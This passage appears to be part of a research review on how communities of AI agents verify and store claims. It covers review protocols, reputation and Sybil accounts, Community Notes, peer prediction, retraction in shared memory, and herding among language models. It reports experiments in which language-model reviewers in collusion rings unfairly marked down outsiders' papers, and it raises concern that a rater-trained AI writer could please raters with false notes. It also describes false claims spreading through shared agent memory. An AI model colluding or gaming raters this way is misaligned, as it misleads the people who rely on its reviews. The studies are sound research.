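Johnson tested part of this design on 100 simulated agents and 1,000 items. The agents were scripts, not language models, and each followed one of seven patterns. For example, honest agents voted by an item's true quality, lazy ones approved everything, and sycophants copied the voter with the highest reputation. In the first scenario, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% malicious. In the second, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. Five reviewers judged each item, and Johnson ran each version 30 times.

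| Rule | Precision, first scenario | Recall, first scenario | Precision, more bad actors | Recall, more bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.807 | 0.973 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.971 | 0.740 | 0.903 |
| One trusted agent decides | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.621 | 0.771 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 1.000 |

The protocol beat majority vote in both scenarios, and its advantage was larger when there were more bad actors. But about one in six accepted items fell short of the quality threshold. The threshold was fairly strict, so some of those items were mediocre rather than plainly wrong.

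The bottom row shows that agents in the second scenario also submitted worse items, which by itself lowers precision. Voting didn't become more lenient, since the full protocol accepted about 22% of substandard items in the first scenario and 18% in the second, and majority vote accepted about 27% and 24%. The extra bad actors did harm by submitting poor items and by blocking good ones, and the blocking reduced recall under majority vote from 97% to 90%.

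Johnson then switched off one feature at a time. Without hidden votes, precision fell by 8.2 points in the first scenario and 8.6 in the second. Without reputation, it fell by 3.2 and 6.9 points. Removing deliberation made no significant difference. Removing the penalties for misconduct made no difference because no agent broke enough rules to receive one.

The ranking is plausible, but the effect sizes come from the agents' scripts. Visible votes did harm because Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to copy the votes they saw, and real language models might copy more or less. The evidence on deliberation is even weaker, because discussing an item in the simulation simply made an agent's judgement somewhat more accurate, and no agent changed its mind in response to an argument. The experiments with real models, in which debate did about as well as voting, are better evidence on deliberation.

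The simulation also left out acceptance by silence, which Johnson expects to handle most items in practice. Hidden votes are still worth adopting first, because they need no record of past behaviour and almost no resources from a platform.

### Reputation for agreeing

An agent in this protocol gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision, whether or not that decision is right. Suppose the community is wrong about a fifth of the items it votes on. An agent that is always right will agree with the outcome 80% of the time, and its reputation will approach 0.8. An agent that always predicts the majority and votes with it will have a reputation approaching 1.0. The protocol would then give more weight to the agent that follows the majority than to the one that is always right, which would lose influence on the topics where the community most needs correcting.

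Johnson recognises the circularity in arguing that honest agents end up with more weight, since the argument assumes they already hold most of it. It shows that a good community can stay good, but not that a bad one will improve. Honesty also isn't enough, because honest agents built on similar models can make the same mistakes.

The protocol addresses this mainly through later disputes. When a challenge succeeds, everyone who approved the item loses a lot of reputation and the challenger gains some. Reviewers who contribute to the discussion also earn a small bonus, whichever side wins. This helps if the second panel can see what the first one missed. If both panels share the same misconception, the challenge fails and the challenger is penalized.

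A better approach is to tie reputation to results that don't depend on votes. A platform could rerun the code behind a random sample of items, or insert drafts with a known flaw, and let only those cases change an agent's score. In the example, the expert's score would then approach 1.0 and the conformist's would approach 0.8. This works only for claims that somebody can check by a stronger method, but an agent's record on those claims gives some indication of how much to trust it on others.

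### Many accounts and many friends

Reputation is also vulnerable to Sybil identities, which are many accounts controlled by one party. Johnson shows that a party with m new accounts gains at most about m times the minimum weight until those accounts earn more. But if the minimum weight is 0.05, 76 new accounts together outweigh five established reviewers with weight 0.75 each, and by one count the average owner on Moltbook had more than 76 accounts.

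Johnson's rules bar newcomers from reviewing until they have built up a record, so an attacker would first have to make each account useful for a while. This would be a serious obstacle for people, but someone running a thousand agents would mostly just have to wait, and Johnson calls it a weak barrier against a patient adversary. The suggested remedies are to limit how fast accounts can be created, to charge or register their owners, and to look for accounts that behave alike. Counting votes per owner would solve most of the problem if the platform could identify the owners.

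Separate owners can also agree to help each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated large scientific conferences in which some reviewers belong to a ring and give each other's papers top scores. What mattered most was how papers reached reviewers. If a paper gets R reviewers at random from A − 1 candidates, and m of those are the author's allies, the expected number of allies on the panel is

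E = Rm/(A − 1)

If reviewers are assigned at random, a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper can expect an average of 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.0076, allies reviewing each of its papers. The ring got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When reviewers could bid for papers and the conference granted 30% of the allies' bids, it got 71% accepted this way. A bigger pool doesn't help in that case, because allies can still bid for each other's papers.

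This is a problem for Johnson's protocol, which lets any established agent review any item and so in effect grants every bid. The simulation assigned reviewers at random, so its results don't cover the arrangement that the protocol recommends. The protocol could easily be changed to assign reviewers at random. Human conferences use bidding largely to match papers with experts, and agents built on general-purpose models would probably lose less from a random match within a broad field than human reviewers would.

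Li and colleagues also ran 90 smaller conferences with real language models, each with 50 agents and, where collusion was possible, two rings of five. Ring members helped each other and also marked down outsiders' papers unfairly. DeepSeek agents in rings did this in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for other reviewers, and Qwen agents did so in 30%, compared with 13%. Part of this was rational, since the rings were trying to maximise their joint acceptances. But when Li and colleagues told members to count only their own papers, the gap remained, at 39% against 12% for DeepSeek and 26% against 15% for Qwen. The prompts spelled out the option to mark papers down, so these rates show how readily the models used it, not how often they would do so without being told about it.

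### Journals that make authors review

Some agent journals already have rules against these problems. MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam started in November 2026, lets agents publish only with credits they earn by reviewing. Torres reports that an editor must judge each review adequate before the reviewer earns a credit, that panels mix model families where possible, and that anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision.

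Paying for adequate reviews, rather than for agreement, lets a lone dissenter earn as much as anyone else. It also makes the supply of reviews grow with the number of papers. But the scheme depends on how adequacy is judged. An editor who read only the reviews at the *Journal of Agent Research* might well have found them adequate, although they hardly distinguished sound drafts from flawed ones.

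Mixed panels are sensible, though some models grade much more harshly than others, as they did at Agents4Science. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, summarises a preprint in which models' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six. A journal could correct for this by comparing each score with the same model's usual scores, so that a 4 from a harsh reviewer counts for more than a 4 from a lenient one.

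Another agent journal, Agentic PolSci, concentrates on conflicts of interest. Its *Review process* bars reviewers who share an owner with any author and gives less weight to reviewers with poor reputations. If the journal can't find two outside reviewers, it uses its own agents and labels their reviews as in-house in the public record. The ownership rule stops accidental conflicts and careless cheating, but not someone who registers under two names.

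### Community Notes

The largest test of AI contributions under a collective rule is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since September 2025, outside developers have also been able to run AI systems that write notes. X adopted a division of labour that *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

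A note doesn't win by simple majority. The algorithm looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. Roughly, it models each rating as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and estimates all of these from the data. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both sides like it, the slant can't explain that, so the estimated helpfulness rises. X shows the note widely once this number passes a threshold.

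*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI writers earn the right to take part in Community Notes. Each needs an account with a verified phone number and must pass automatic tests on 50 notes, for example that at least 95% have working links. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

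This reputation system differs from Johnson's because a good record lets an AI submit more notes but never gives it a vote. Someone with a thousand accounts would therefore get more chances to persuade the raters, but no control over the verdict.

Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, also built its largest AI writer. In June 2026, this AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while its notes took up only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%.

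Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independently compared 1,614 notes published by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with strong views, especially on the right. AI notes reached "helpful" status less often (13% compared with 18%), but X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

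Notes that raters find helpful also seem to be accurate, but helpfulness does not guarantee accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. The new AI writer learns from past ratings what raters like, and it deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad. This is efficient, but a writer trained to please raters could eventually learn to please them with notes that are wrong. Requiring approval from both political sides guards against partisan errors but not against mistakes that both sides make.

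Recall is the more obvious weakness. A note needs about ten ratings to be accepted, and 54% of the undecided notes had fewer. The volunteers' attention limits the system, so its designers put much of their effort into not wasting it. An exchange where thousands of agents post claims all day would run out of human raters much sooner.

Critics also worry about who writes the notes. A Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. Indicator later objected that a project meant to involve the public had passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". As long as people rate the notes, this concentration affects which posts get notes more than whether the notes are right.

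Johnson's test of the protocol doesn't show whether agents could also do the rating, because it used people's ratings of 1,670 existing notes. The protocol reproduced 98.9% of Community Notes' decisions, compared with 99.1% for a plain majority. It did 1.5 points better on notes with few ratings (about three notes) and 3.2 points worse on those with more than 200 (about seven notes), so all the methods agree on easy cases. Bridging would be harder with agents, because the algorithm relies on raters who disagree for lasting reasons, and copies of one model may disagree mostly at random.

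### Rewarding honest reports when nobody knows the answer

Economists have studied how to reward honest judgements when there is no answer key. Their method, peer prediction, goes back to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. It rewards a reviewer according to how well its report predicts that of another, randomly chosen reviewer.

Suppose half of all items are good, and each reviewer independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks an item is good should expect another reviewer to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If it thinks the item is bad, it should expect the other to say "good" with probability 0.32. The platform turns each report into the matching prediction, q, and pays

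1 − (x − q)²

where x is 1 if the other reviewer says "good" and 0 if not. If the others are honest, a reviewer with a good impression earns 0.78 on average by saying so and 0.65 by lying. Honesty pays, although the platform never learns which items are good.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out two weaknesses. First, a reviewer's impression must carry information about the other reviewer's, or there is nothing to reward. Second, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes. If every reviewer says "good" about everything, each earns 0.90, which is more than honest reviewers earn, and no single reviewer gains by answering differently.

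Later methods fix the second problem by looking at many items together. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes payments whose average equals a measure of how much two reviewers' reports reveal about each other. One version uses the determinant of the table of their joint answers, which for two possible answers is

P(both say good) × P(both say bad) − P(only the first says good) × P(only the second says good)

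Honest reviewers in the example get 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. Reviewers who always say "good" get zero.

Shared errors are a harder problem for agents. Suppose two reviewers report whether an item is well written instead of whether it is true, and they agree 95% of the time. If half the items are well written, their determinant is about 0.225, more than twice that of honest reviewers who try to judge the truth. Peer prediction rewards any signal the reviewers share, and models trained on similar text share many. Johnson gives this as a reason to prefer reputation, but a reputation based on agreement has the same flaw.

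*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy in a large, representative pool of agents, even when they start with different beliefs. The proof assumes that these starting beliefs are independent draws from one distribution, which would not hold if a thousand accounts had the same owner.

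An agent has no use for money, so payments or scores will change its reports only if its owner cares about them or a developer uses them in training. If reviewers can score higher by judging style instead of truth, training on those scores would teach them to judge style. Mixing in items with known answers would also help with this, since a reviewer that judges only style will fail on a well-written draft with a planted error.

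## Can the stored record stay reliable?

Accepting a claim helps a community only if later agents can find it and tell whether anyone has since refuted it. Human scientists remember some of the papers that turned out to be wrong. Many agents start each run with no memory of the previous one, so they can use earlier claims and refutations only if the record holds them and a search returns them.

Without a shared record, agents repeat each other's mistakes. In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a proposal from the software organisation Mozilla.ai, Wilson (2026) complains that every agent rediscovers pitfalls, such as incompatible software versions, that thousands of others have already dealt with. Two stores for coding agents are now meant to prevent this. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, launched a version for agents in June. Mozilla.ai runs *cq exchange*,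 where agents can keep what they learn private or put it in a public commons. The underlying project, cq, is open source (InfoQ, 2026).

According to Techzine, Mozilla.ai argues that knowledge confirmed by several agents across several codebases deserves more weight than one model's best guess. This is reasonable if each agent applied the fix to its own code and saw it work, but if the agents only read the entry and agreed with it, they may share a mistake. Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurate either store's entries are.

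### Finding what is there

Agents usually search a store for entries that resemble their question. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) points out that such a search can return entries that look similar but aren't relevant, and that agents often assume whatever they retrieve is accurate. The search can also miss relevant entries. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* that a plan to hold a meeting may depend on a fact about travel that shares no words with it.

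Agents may also not look for existing work they could reuse. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave coding agents series of related tasks in real software projects. Over time, the agents explored less of the relevant code and reused less of their own earlier work, even when all of it was in their workspace. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic. The share of tests the agents passed barely changed, so an owner who watched only the test results wouldn't have noticed the duplication.

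Code differs from a record of claims, but the result is relevant to the dispute between Povich and Lackey about forgotten papers. These agents increasingly left their own files unread, like the unopened letter Lackey describes.

### Conclusions that rest on other claims

Errors in a record accumulate when agents build on it. Suppose a conclusion needs ten stored claims, each of which is true with probability 95%, and the errors are independent. All ten are true with probability

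0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of the time the conclusion lacks the support it needs, even if the agent that drew it reasoned perfectly. (It may still be true by luck.) If a later conclusion needs ten conclusions like this one, it rests on 100 original claims, and the chance that all of them are true is only 0.6%.

For the first conclusion to be 95% reliable, each of its ten claims would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Formal proofs and good verifiers can reach that level, but most other checks agents use can't. In Johnson's simulation, for example, only 83% of the claims the full protocol accepted were good.

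Real records may be somewhat more reliable than this calculation suggests. Errors tend to cluster, which makes voting less reliable but helps here, because more conclusions then depend on no false claims. In the beta-binomial model used for voting, with a correlation of 0.2, all ten claims are true 76% of the time. A conclusion may also have more than one line of support. If either of two separate sets of ten independent claims is enough to support it, at least one set is entirely true 84% of the time.

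The main remedy is to find false claims and withdraw them, along with anything that rests only on them. Each claim needs provenance, so that somebody can recheck it. The record needs a version history, so that an agent that relied on a claim in May can see what the claim was in May. Claims also need links to the claims they rest on, because a withdrawal has to reach everything built on the withdrawn claim.

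### Three designs

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a shared publication history for the agents of a laboratory or small research community. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) adapts for research projects the approach of Git, which programmers use to track every change to their code. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a public platform where agents publish and review papers.

| | Symposium | XScientist | Traxia |
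|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Author, date, and citations as precise as one cell of a table | Hashes that tie results to their code and output | Signed papers with written reasoning steps |
| Versions | Permanent entries, with corrections as new entries | Permanent entries, including recorded failures | A new version for each update |
| Links between claims | Each claim names its evidence, assumptions or earlier claims | Typed links such as "supports" and "depends on" | A list of supporting and cited papers |
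| Withdrawal | A new entry that names the old one | A new entry or a recorded rollback | A score that flags papers citing the withdrawn one |
| Test | A synthetic example only | 20 real runs and 120 damaged copies | None reported |

Symposium has the most careful rules about evidence. An agent can cite data as evidence only if whoever published it declared it suitable for that use. Authors should also disclose when two pieces of evidence share a source. In Pratt's invented example, an agent cites a study's measurements of four cancer cell lines and also the study's statement that the result holds for the whole tumour type. The agent notes that these are data and interpretation from one study, not two studies that agree.

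Withdrawal is weaker in Symposium. Citations point only to earlier entries, so finding everything that rests on a withdrawn claim means searching the record for entries that name the claim, then for entries that name those, and so on. The old citations also remain valid as a history of what their authors relied on. An agent that doesn't search for later entries could miss the withdrawal and keep using the claim.

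Of the three, only XScientist has a real test. Luo ran 20 machine-learning experiments on a public breast cancer dataset and saved each one as a package. Luo then made six copies of each package and damaged each in a different way, for example by changing or deleting the code or altering a result. The combined checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 intact packages.

No single kind of check caught every problem. Rerunning the experiment caught an altered result but not an extra line of code that left the result unchanged. Comparing hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents) caught the extra line but not a link to a missing step.

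But plain Git also caught all 120 damaged copies. Git reported only which file had changed, while XScientist reported what was wrong, such as a step in the history that led back to itself. XScientist also used hashes stored in the package itself, so it didn't need an intact copy for comparison as Git did. This is convenient, but someone who controls the package can alter a result and recalculate the hashes. None of the damage involved a false premise or a withdrawn claim, so the test provides little evidence about whether the contents of such a record stay reliable.

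Traxia has the most explicit mechanism for withdrawal. Authors can designate a paper as "living", and the platform then calculates a staleness score:

φ = 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δₙ)

For each work in the paper's list, δ is 1 after a retraction, 0.6 after a major revision and 0.2 after a minor correction. If the score exceeds 0.3, the platform flags the paper and notifies its author. A minor correction to one work gives a score of only 0.2, but minor corrections to two works give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is enough to flag the paper.

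Dogah chose these values provisionally, and the formula has at least two problems. A paper's score rises to 1 when a work it cites is retracted, even if the paper mentioned that work only in passing. The score also counts only direct citations. If paper C cites B and B cites A, retracting A flags B, but C's score doesn't change until someone revises or retracts B, and B's author can leave the flag in place.

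### What a withdrawal has to reach

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested withdrawal with real retractions. A Claude model read 300 abstracts of cancer papers, including 61 from retracted papers, and built a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). Of the graph's 24,381 items, 2,784 were claims taken directly from the abstracts. The rest were derived, such as logical consequences, short summaries, and decisions that two names referred to the same thing.

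After the retractions, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item in their top ten that had lost its support. Choudhary says current systems delete the claims that came only from retracted papers, but doing this reduced the share of affected searches only to 28.0%. Most of the contamination was in the derived items.

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers also introduces unrelated changes, because the model's output varies from run to run. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. Someone comparing the old graph with the new one couldn't tell which differences came from the retractions.

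Choudhary instead had the model write a "receipt" as it created each item. A receipt lists one or more sets of claims, each supposedly sufficient to support the item. After a retraction, a program deletes every item that has no intact set left. The deletion took milliseconds and reduced contaminated searches to 0.8%. At list prices, the receipts for the whole graph would have cost about 30 cents.

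However, the receipts are the model's own account of its reasons, and they were often wrong. To check them, Choudhary removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. For decisions about names, the receipts agreed with this test 68% of the time. For summaries, they agreed in only two of six clear cases, and in ten further random withdrawals, 41% of 109 summary receipts were wrong. In both sets of summary tests, every error meant keeping a summary that should have been removed.

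The receipt for a summary didn't show which evidence supported each sentence, so evidence for one sentence could count as support for the whole summary. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts passed the test in all 61 clear cases. In a second test, which withdrew a type of relation instead of a set of papers, 88% passed. This is a good reason to store single claims instead of whole papers, although the model also wrote much shorter sentences when it had to justify each one.

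An operator who doesn't trust the receipts for summaries can delete every summary that is partly based on a retracted paper. This reduced the share of contaminated searches to 0.4%, and searches still found 99.9% of what they would have found after a perfect cleanup.

These percentages measure what a model would still conclude, which can differ from what the remaining evidence supports. If the model learned a retracted finding in training, it may reach the same conclusion without the evidence, and the test will count the item as sound. The graphs were also small, and all the models came from one company.

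Another weak point appeared during the study when the software mistakenly saved a usage-limit notice as the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two graphs came out empty. A simple check for empty graphs caught the problem, which no audit of the model's reasoning would have found.

Stored knowledge can be reliably corrected only if its derivation is recorded from the start. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that can undo beliefs and some of the actions based on them, but acknowledges that the system can't repair anything whose derivation wasn't recorded. If an agent has already paid a refund because of a false belief, the system may only be able to log the damage.

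Wang and colleagues try to recover missing links between beliefs. In their example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so an agent concludes that a review at 3 p.m. is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the first belief but not the second, so a system that replaces only contradicted entries may still book the review. Their system, StateGraph, asks a model whether the second belief would hold if the first were false. If not, and nothing else supports the second belief, StateGraph withdraws it too.

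StateGraph's designers compared it with their own version of a rival system on 50 cases they had written. On a score that combines precision and recall, StateGraph was 6.9 points better at finding affected entries one step away and 26 points better at three or more steps. The cases may favor StateGraph because its designers wrote them, but one would expect recorded links to help most on long chains.

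Systems also differ in how much they remove. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) defines a rollback that deletes a faulty premise and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. StateGraph and Choudhary's program keep a conclusion that has other support. If two sets of ten claims each supported a conclusion, the full rollback would delete the conclusion because of one false claim, even if the other set were entirely true.

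Agents also have to learn that a claim has been withdrawn before they act on it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that marks outdated entries as inactive. The paper also describes a set of tests, including one that measures how long new facts take to reach other agents. Informing agents is harder on an open exchange, because an agent may have copied a claim into its own notes, which no platform can access.

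### How a false claim gains false support

A claim can gain support from texts that copied it. In July 2008, a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name the student had made up. Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014 that the name then appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book published by the University of Chicago. By the time of his report, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence for the name.

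Anyone who checked that reference would have found a real newspaper article that supported the claim. The dates showed that the sourcing was circular, since Randall found no use of the name online from before the student's edit, which could be dated from Wikipedia's version history. An agent record needs the same kind of version history, because agents could complete such a circle in minutes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how false claims enter a shared record and what happens next. Over six rounds, six agents with a shared memory received documents about invented events and proposed claims to store in it. Some of the documents were false. Another agent then answered questions using only the memory. The experiment used three small open models and Claude Opus 5.

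When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97–99% of cases, whichever model it used. This is partly a result of the design, since the agent had no other source, but it could have declined to answer, as it always did when the memory was empty.

A competing true claim helped a lot. With one true claim and one false claim, only 15% of the answers gave the false version alone, though others gave both. With three or more false claims against one true claim, that share rose to 42%. Disputed claims should therefore stay visible next to the claims that contradict them, and copies of a claim shouldn't appear as separate entries.

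Recognising copies is difficult, though. One rule merged texts with nearly the same wording, then accepted a claim only if at least two sources supported it. It rejected word-for-word copies of a false claim but accepted most reworded ones. Overall, it accepted 12–31% of false claims. It accepted only 5–13% of true claims, because many had just one source.

The answering agent gave false answers 6–9% of the time under a rule that accepted only sources labelled as authoritative, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that let it answer regularly. But when Li and colleagues put an authoritative label on a reworded copy of a false claim, the agent repeated the claim 70% of the time.

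Li and colleagues also tested the two-source rule with perfect information about which texts were copies. The rule then rejected every copied claim, true or false. But among claims with two separately written sources, it accepted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. Good provenance can stop a platform from counting one source twice, as with the Brazilian aardvark, but it can't show that the source was right.

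Repetition added few false claims to the shared memory in this experiment. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the memory, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but they still added 27 false claims over 60 runs, compared with 28 before. The agents had mostly been adding agreement to errors already in their documents. Agreement couldn't influence what entered the memory because these runs accepted every claim, but it might on a platform that counts supporters.

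*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, concludes that safety checks on each agent aren't enough when corrupt entries can spread between agents through the shared store. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an agent could be wrong even if it read the memory correctly and reported it honestly.

### When the record becomes training data

A forum's text can also affect models that never search it, because developers train new models partly on text from the web. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and used them to further train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They then tested whether the model repeated common misconceptions, using the TruthfulQA benchmark. For comparison, they trained another copy of the original model on an equal number of Reddit posts.

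| Amount of extra training | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Light | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Heavy | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on agents' Moltbook posts made the model score much lower on truthfulness, but Reddit posts lowered the score slightly more after light training and less after heavy training. The most likely explanation is that training on casual forum posts lowers the score, whether people or agents wrote them. The experiment used one model and one test of truthfulness, so it can't rule out a smaller effect specific to agents. TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether the model picked up particular false claims from Moltbook.

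Brach and colleagues found a more immediate problem. Agents had published passwords, access keys for online services and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in their posts. In designs such as Symposium, nobody can alter an entry, which keeps citations intact but also prevents anyone from deleting a leaked password.

The broader worry about training on machine-written text predates these forums. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that when each generation of models learned mainly from the previous generation's output, the models first lost rare cases and later degenerated, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the collapse depends heavily on new text replacing the old.

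In the simple linear model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed, replacing the data adds the same amount of error each time, so the error after n generations is n times as large. If developers keep the earlier data and add to it, the nth generation's data make up only 1/n of the total, and the error they contribute shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The total error is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

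times that of a single generation, however many generations follow. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues also found in 2024 that selecting good machine-written data with a verifier can prevent the decline. A record that keeps original measurements alongside what agents write about them is closer to these cases than to the one in which models collapsed.

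## How do errors and bad habits spread between agents?

An agent that can't check a claim itself may look at whether other agents have accepted it. This is often sensible, but it can lead a large group to agree on an error even if every member reasons perfectly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of what they called informational cascades.

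### How rational copying locks in an error

Suppose agents decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It also sees what earlier agents decided, but not their test results. At the outset the claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test. In this example the claim is false:

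| Agent | Own test suggests | Earlier decisions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | None | Accept |
| 2 | True | 1 accept | Accept |
| 3 | False | 2 accept | Accept |
| 4 | False | 3 accept | Accept |
| 5 | False | 4 accept | Accept |

The third agent can work out that the first two tests favoured the claim. Its own test went against the claim and cancels one of them, which leaves a 70% chance that the claim is true, so it accepts. The fourth agent knows that the third would have accepted whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that decision. It and every later agent are in the same position as the third. Three of the five tests correctly went against the claim, so a majority of the agents would have rejected it if they had voted separately.

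The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree and cancel out, and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, or about 16%. A cascade of a thousand agents is wrong about as often as five agents voting independently.

But a cascade is easy to break because it rests on only two tests. If one agent reruns the claim's code with a method that is right 95% of the time and publishes a negative result, that result outweighs both tests. Agents should therefore post their evidence along with their verdicts. Hidden voting, as in Johnson's protocol, stops such a cascade from starting.

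### Do language models copy each other?

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others could see how many earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or ranked by popularity. For each of the 13 models tested, 16 groups of 720 agents saw these counts.

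When agents saw the counts, groups built on the same model produced different hit songs. For all 13 models, when titles were ranked, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. In the human experiment, later choices moved closer to people's independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models showed almost no such correction on average with ranked titles.

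Seeing the counts shifted the models' choices about nine times as far as people's when titles were in random order, and four times as far when they were ranked, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, while the models only read lyrics. Choosing a song also has no right answer, so following the crowd may have been harmless.

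Ranking the titles increased the models' shift by 65% on average. Letting agents consider 12 songs instead of four reduced herding. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when the titles were ranked. A platform could probably reduce herding by showing unchecked claims in random order instead of ranking posts by score, as Moltbook's feed does.

Models also follow each other on questions that do have right answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer a question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. When the peers were split, models that had been right switched to a wrong answer 15.6% of the time. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, models that had been wrong corrected themselves more often, but the increase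 was smaller, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Some of this asymmetry is unsurprising, since the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. Discussion can still do more good than harm, because a majority is usually right. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. The effect also varied widely between models, with peers who agreed on a wrong answer changing 96% of one model's right answers but only 18% of another's.

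Qu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models were more likely to change their answers when their peers sounded confident or when the models themselves were unsure. Prompting a model to reason step by step reduced harmful changes only when all its peers were wrong, and prompting it to reflect made it less likely to change its answer at all.

Dissent works better, but small models may need a lot of it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 28% of the time when no peer dissented and 25% when two did. The rate fell to 3.5% when four dissented, which put the wrong answer in the minority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed only 7% of the time without any dissenters, and each dissenter lowered the rate further. A single posted objection may therefore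 help readers built on large models but do little for those built on small ones.

### When an honest agent is wrong

An agent can mislead others without meaning to, for example after reading a false web page. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or three agents in a three-agent debate. They compared each debate with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed.

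When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The two informed agents would have won a vote, but debate gave the third a chance to change their minds. When two or all three were misinformed, debate was often better, by up to 24 points when the debaters also voted at the end. Debate therefore helps most when a majority has been misled, which a platform usually can't know in advance.

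The misinformed agents had influence because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke, not because they were unusually persuasive. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Randomising the order of speakers might be an easy precaution, although the study kept the order fixed within each debate and didn't test this.

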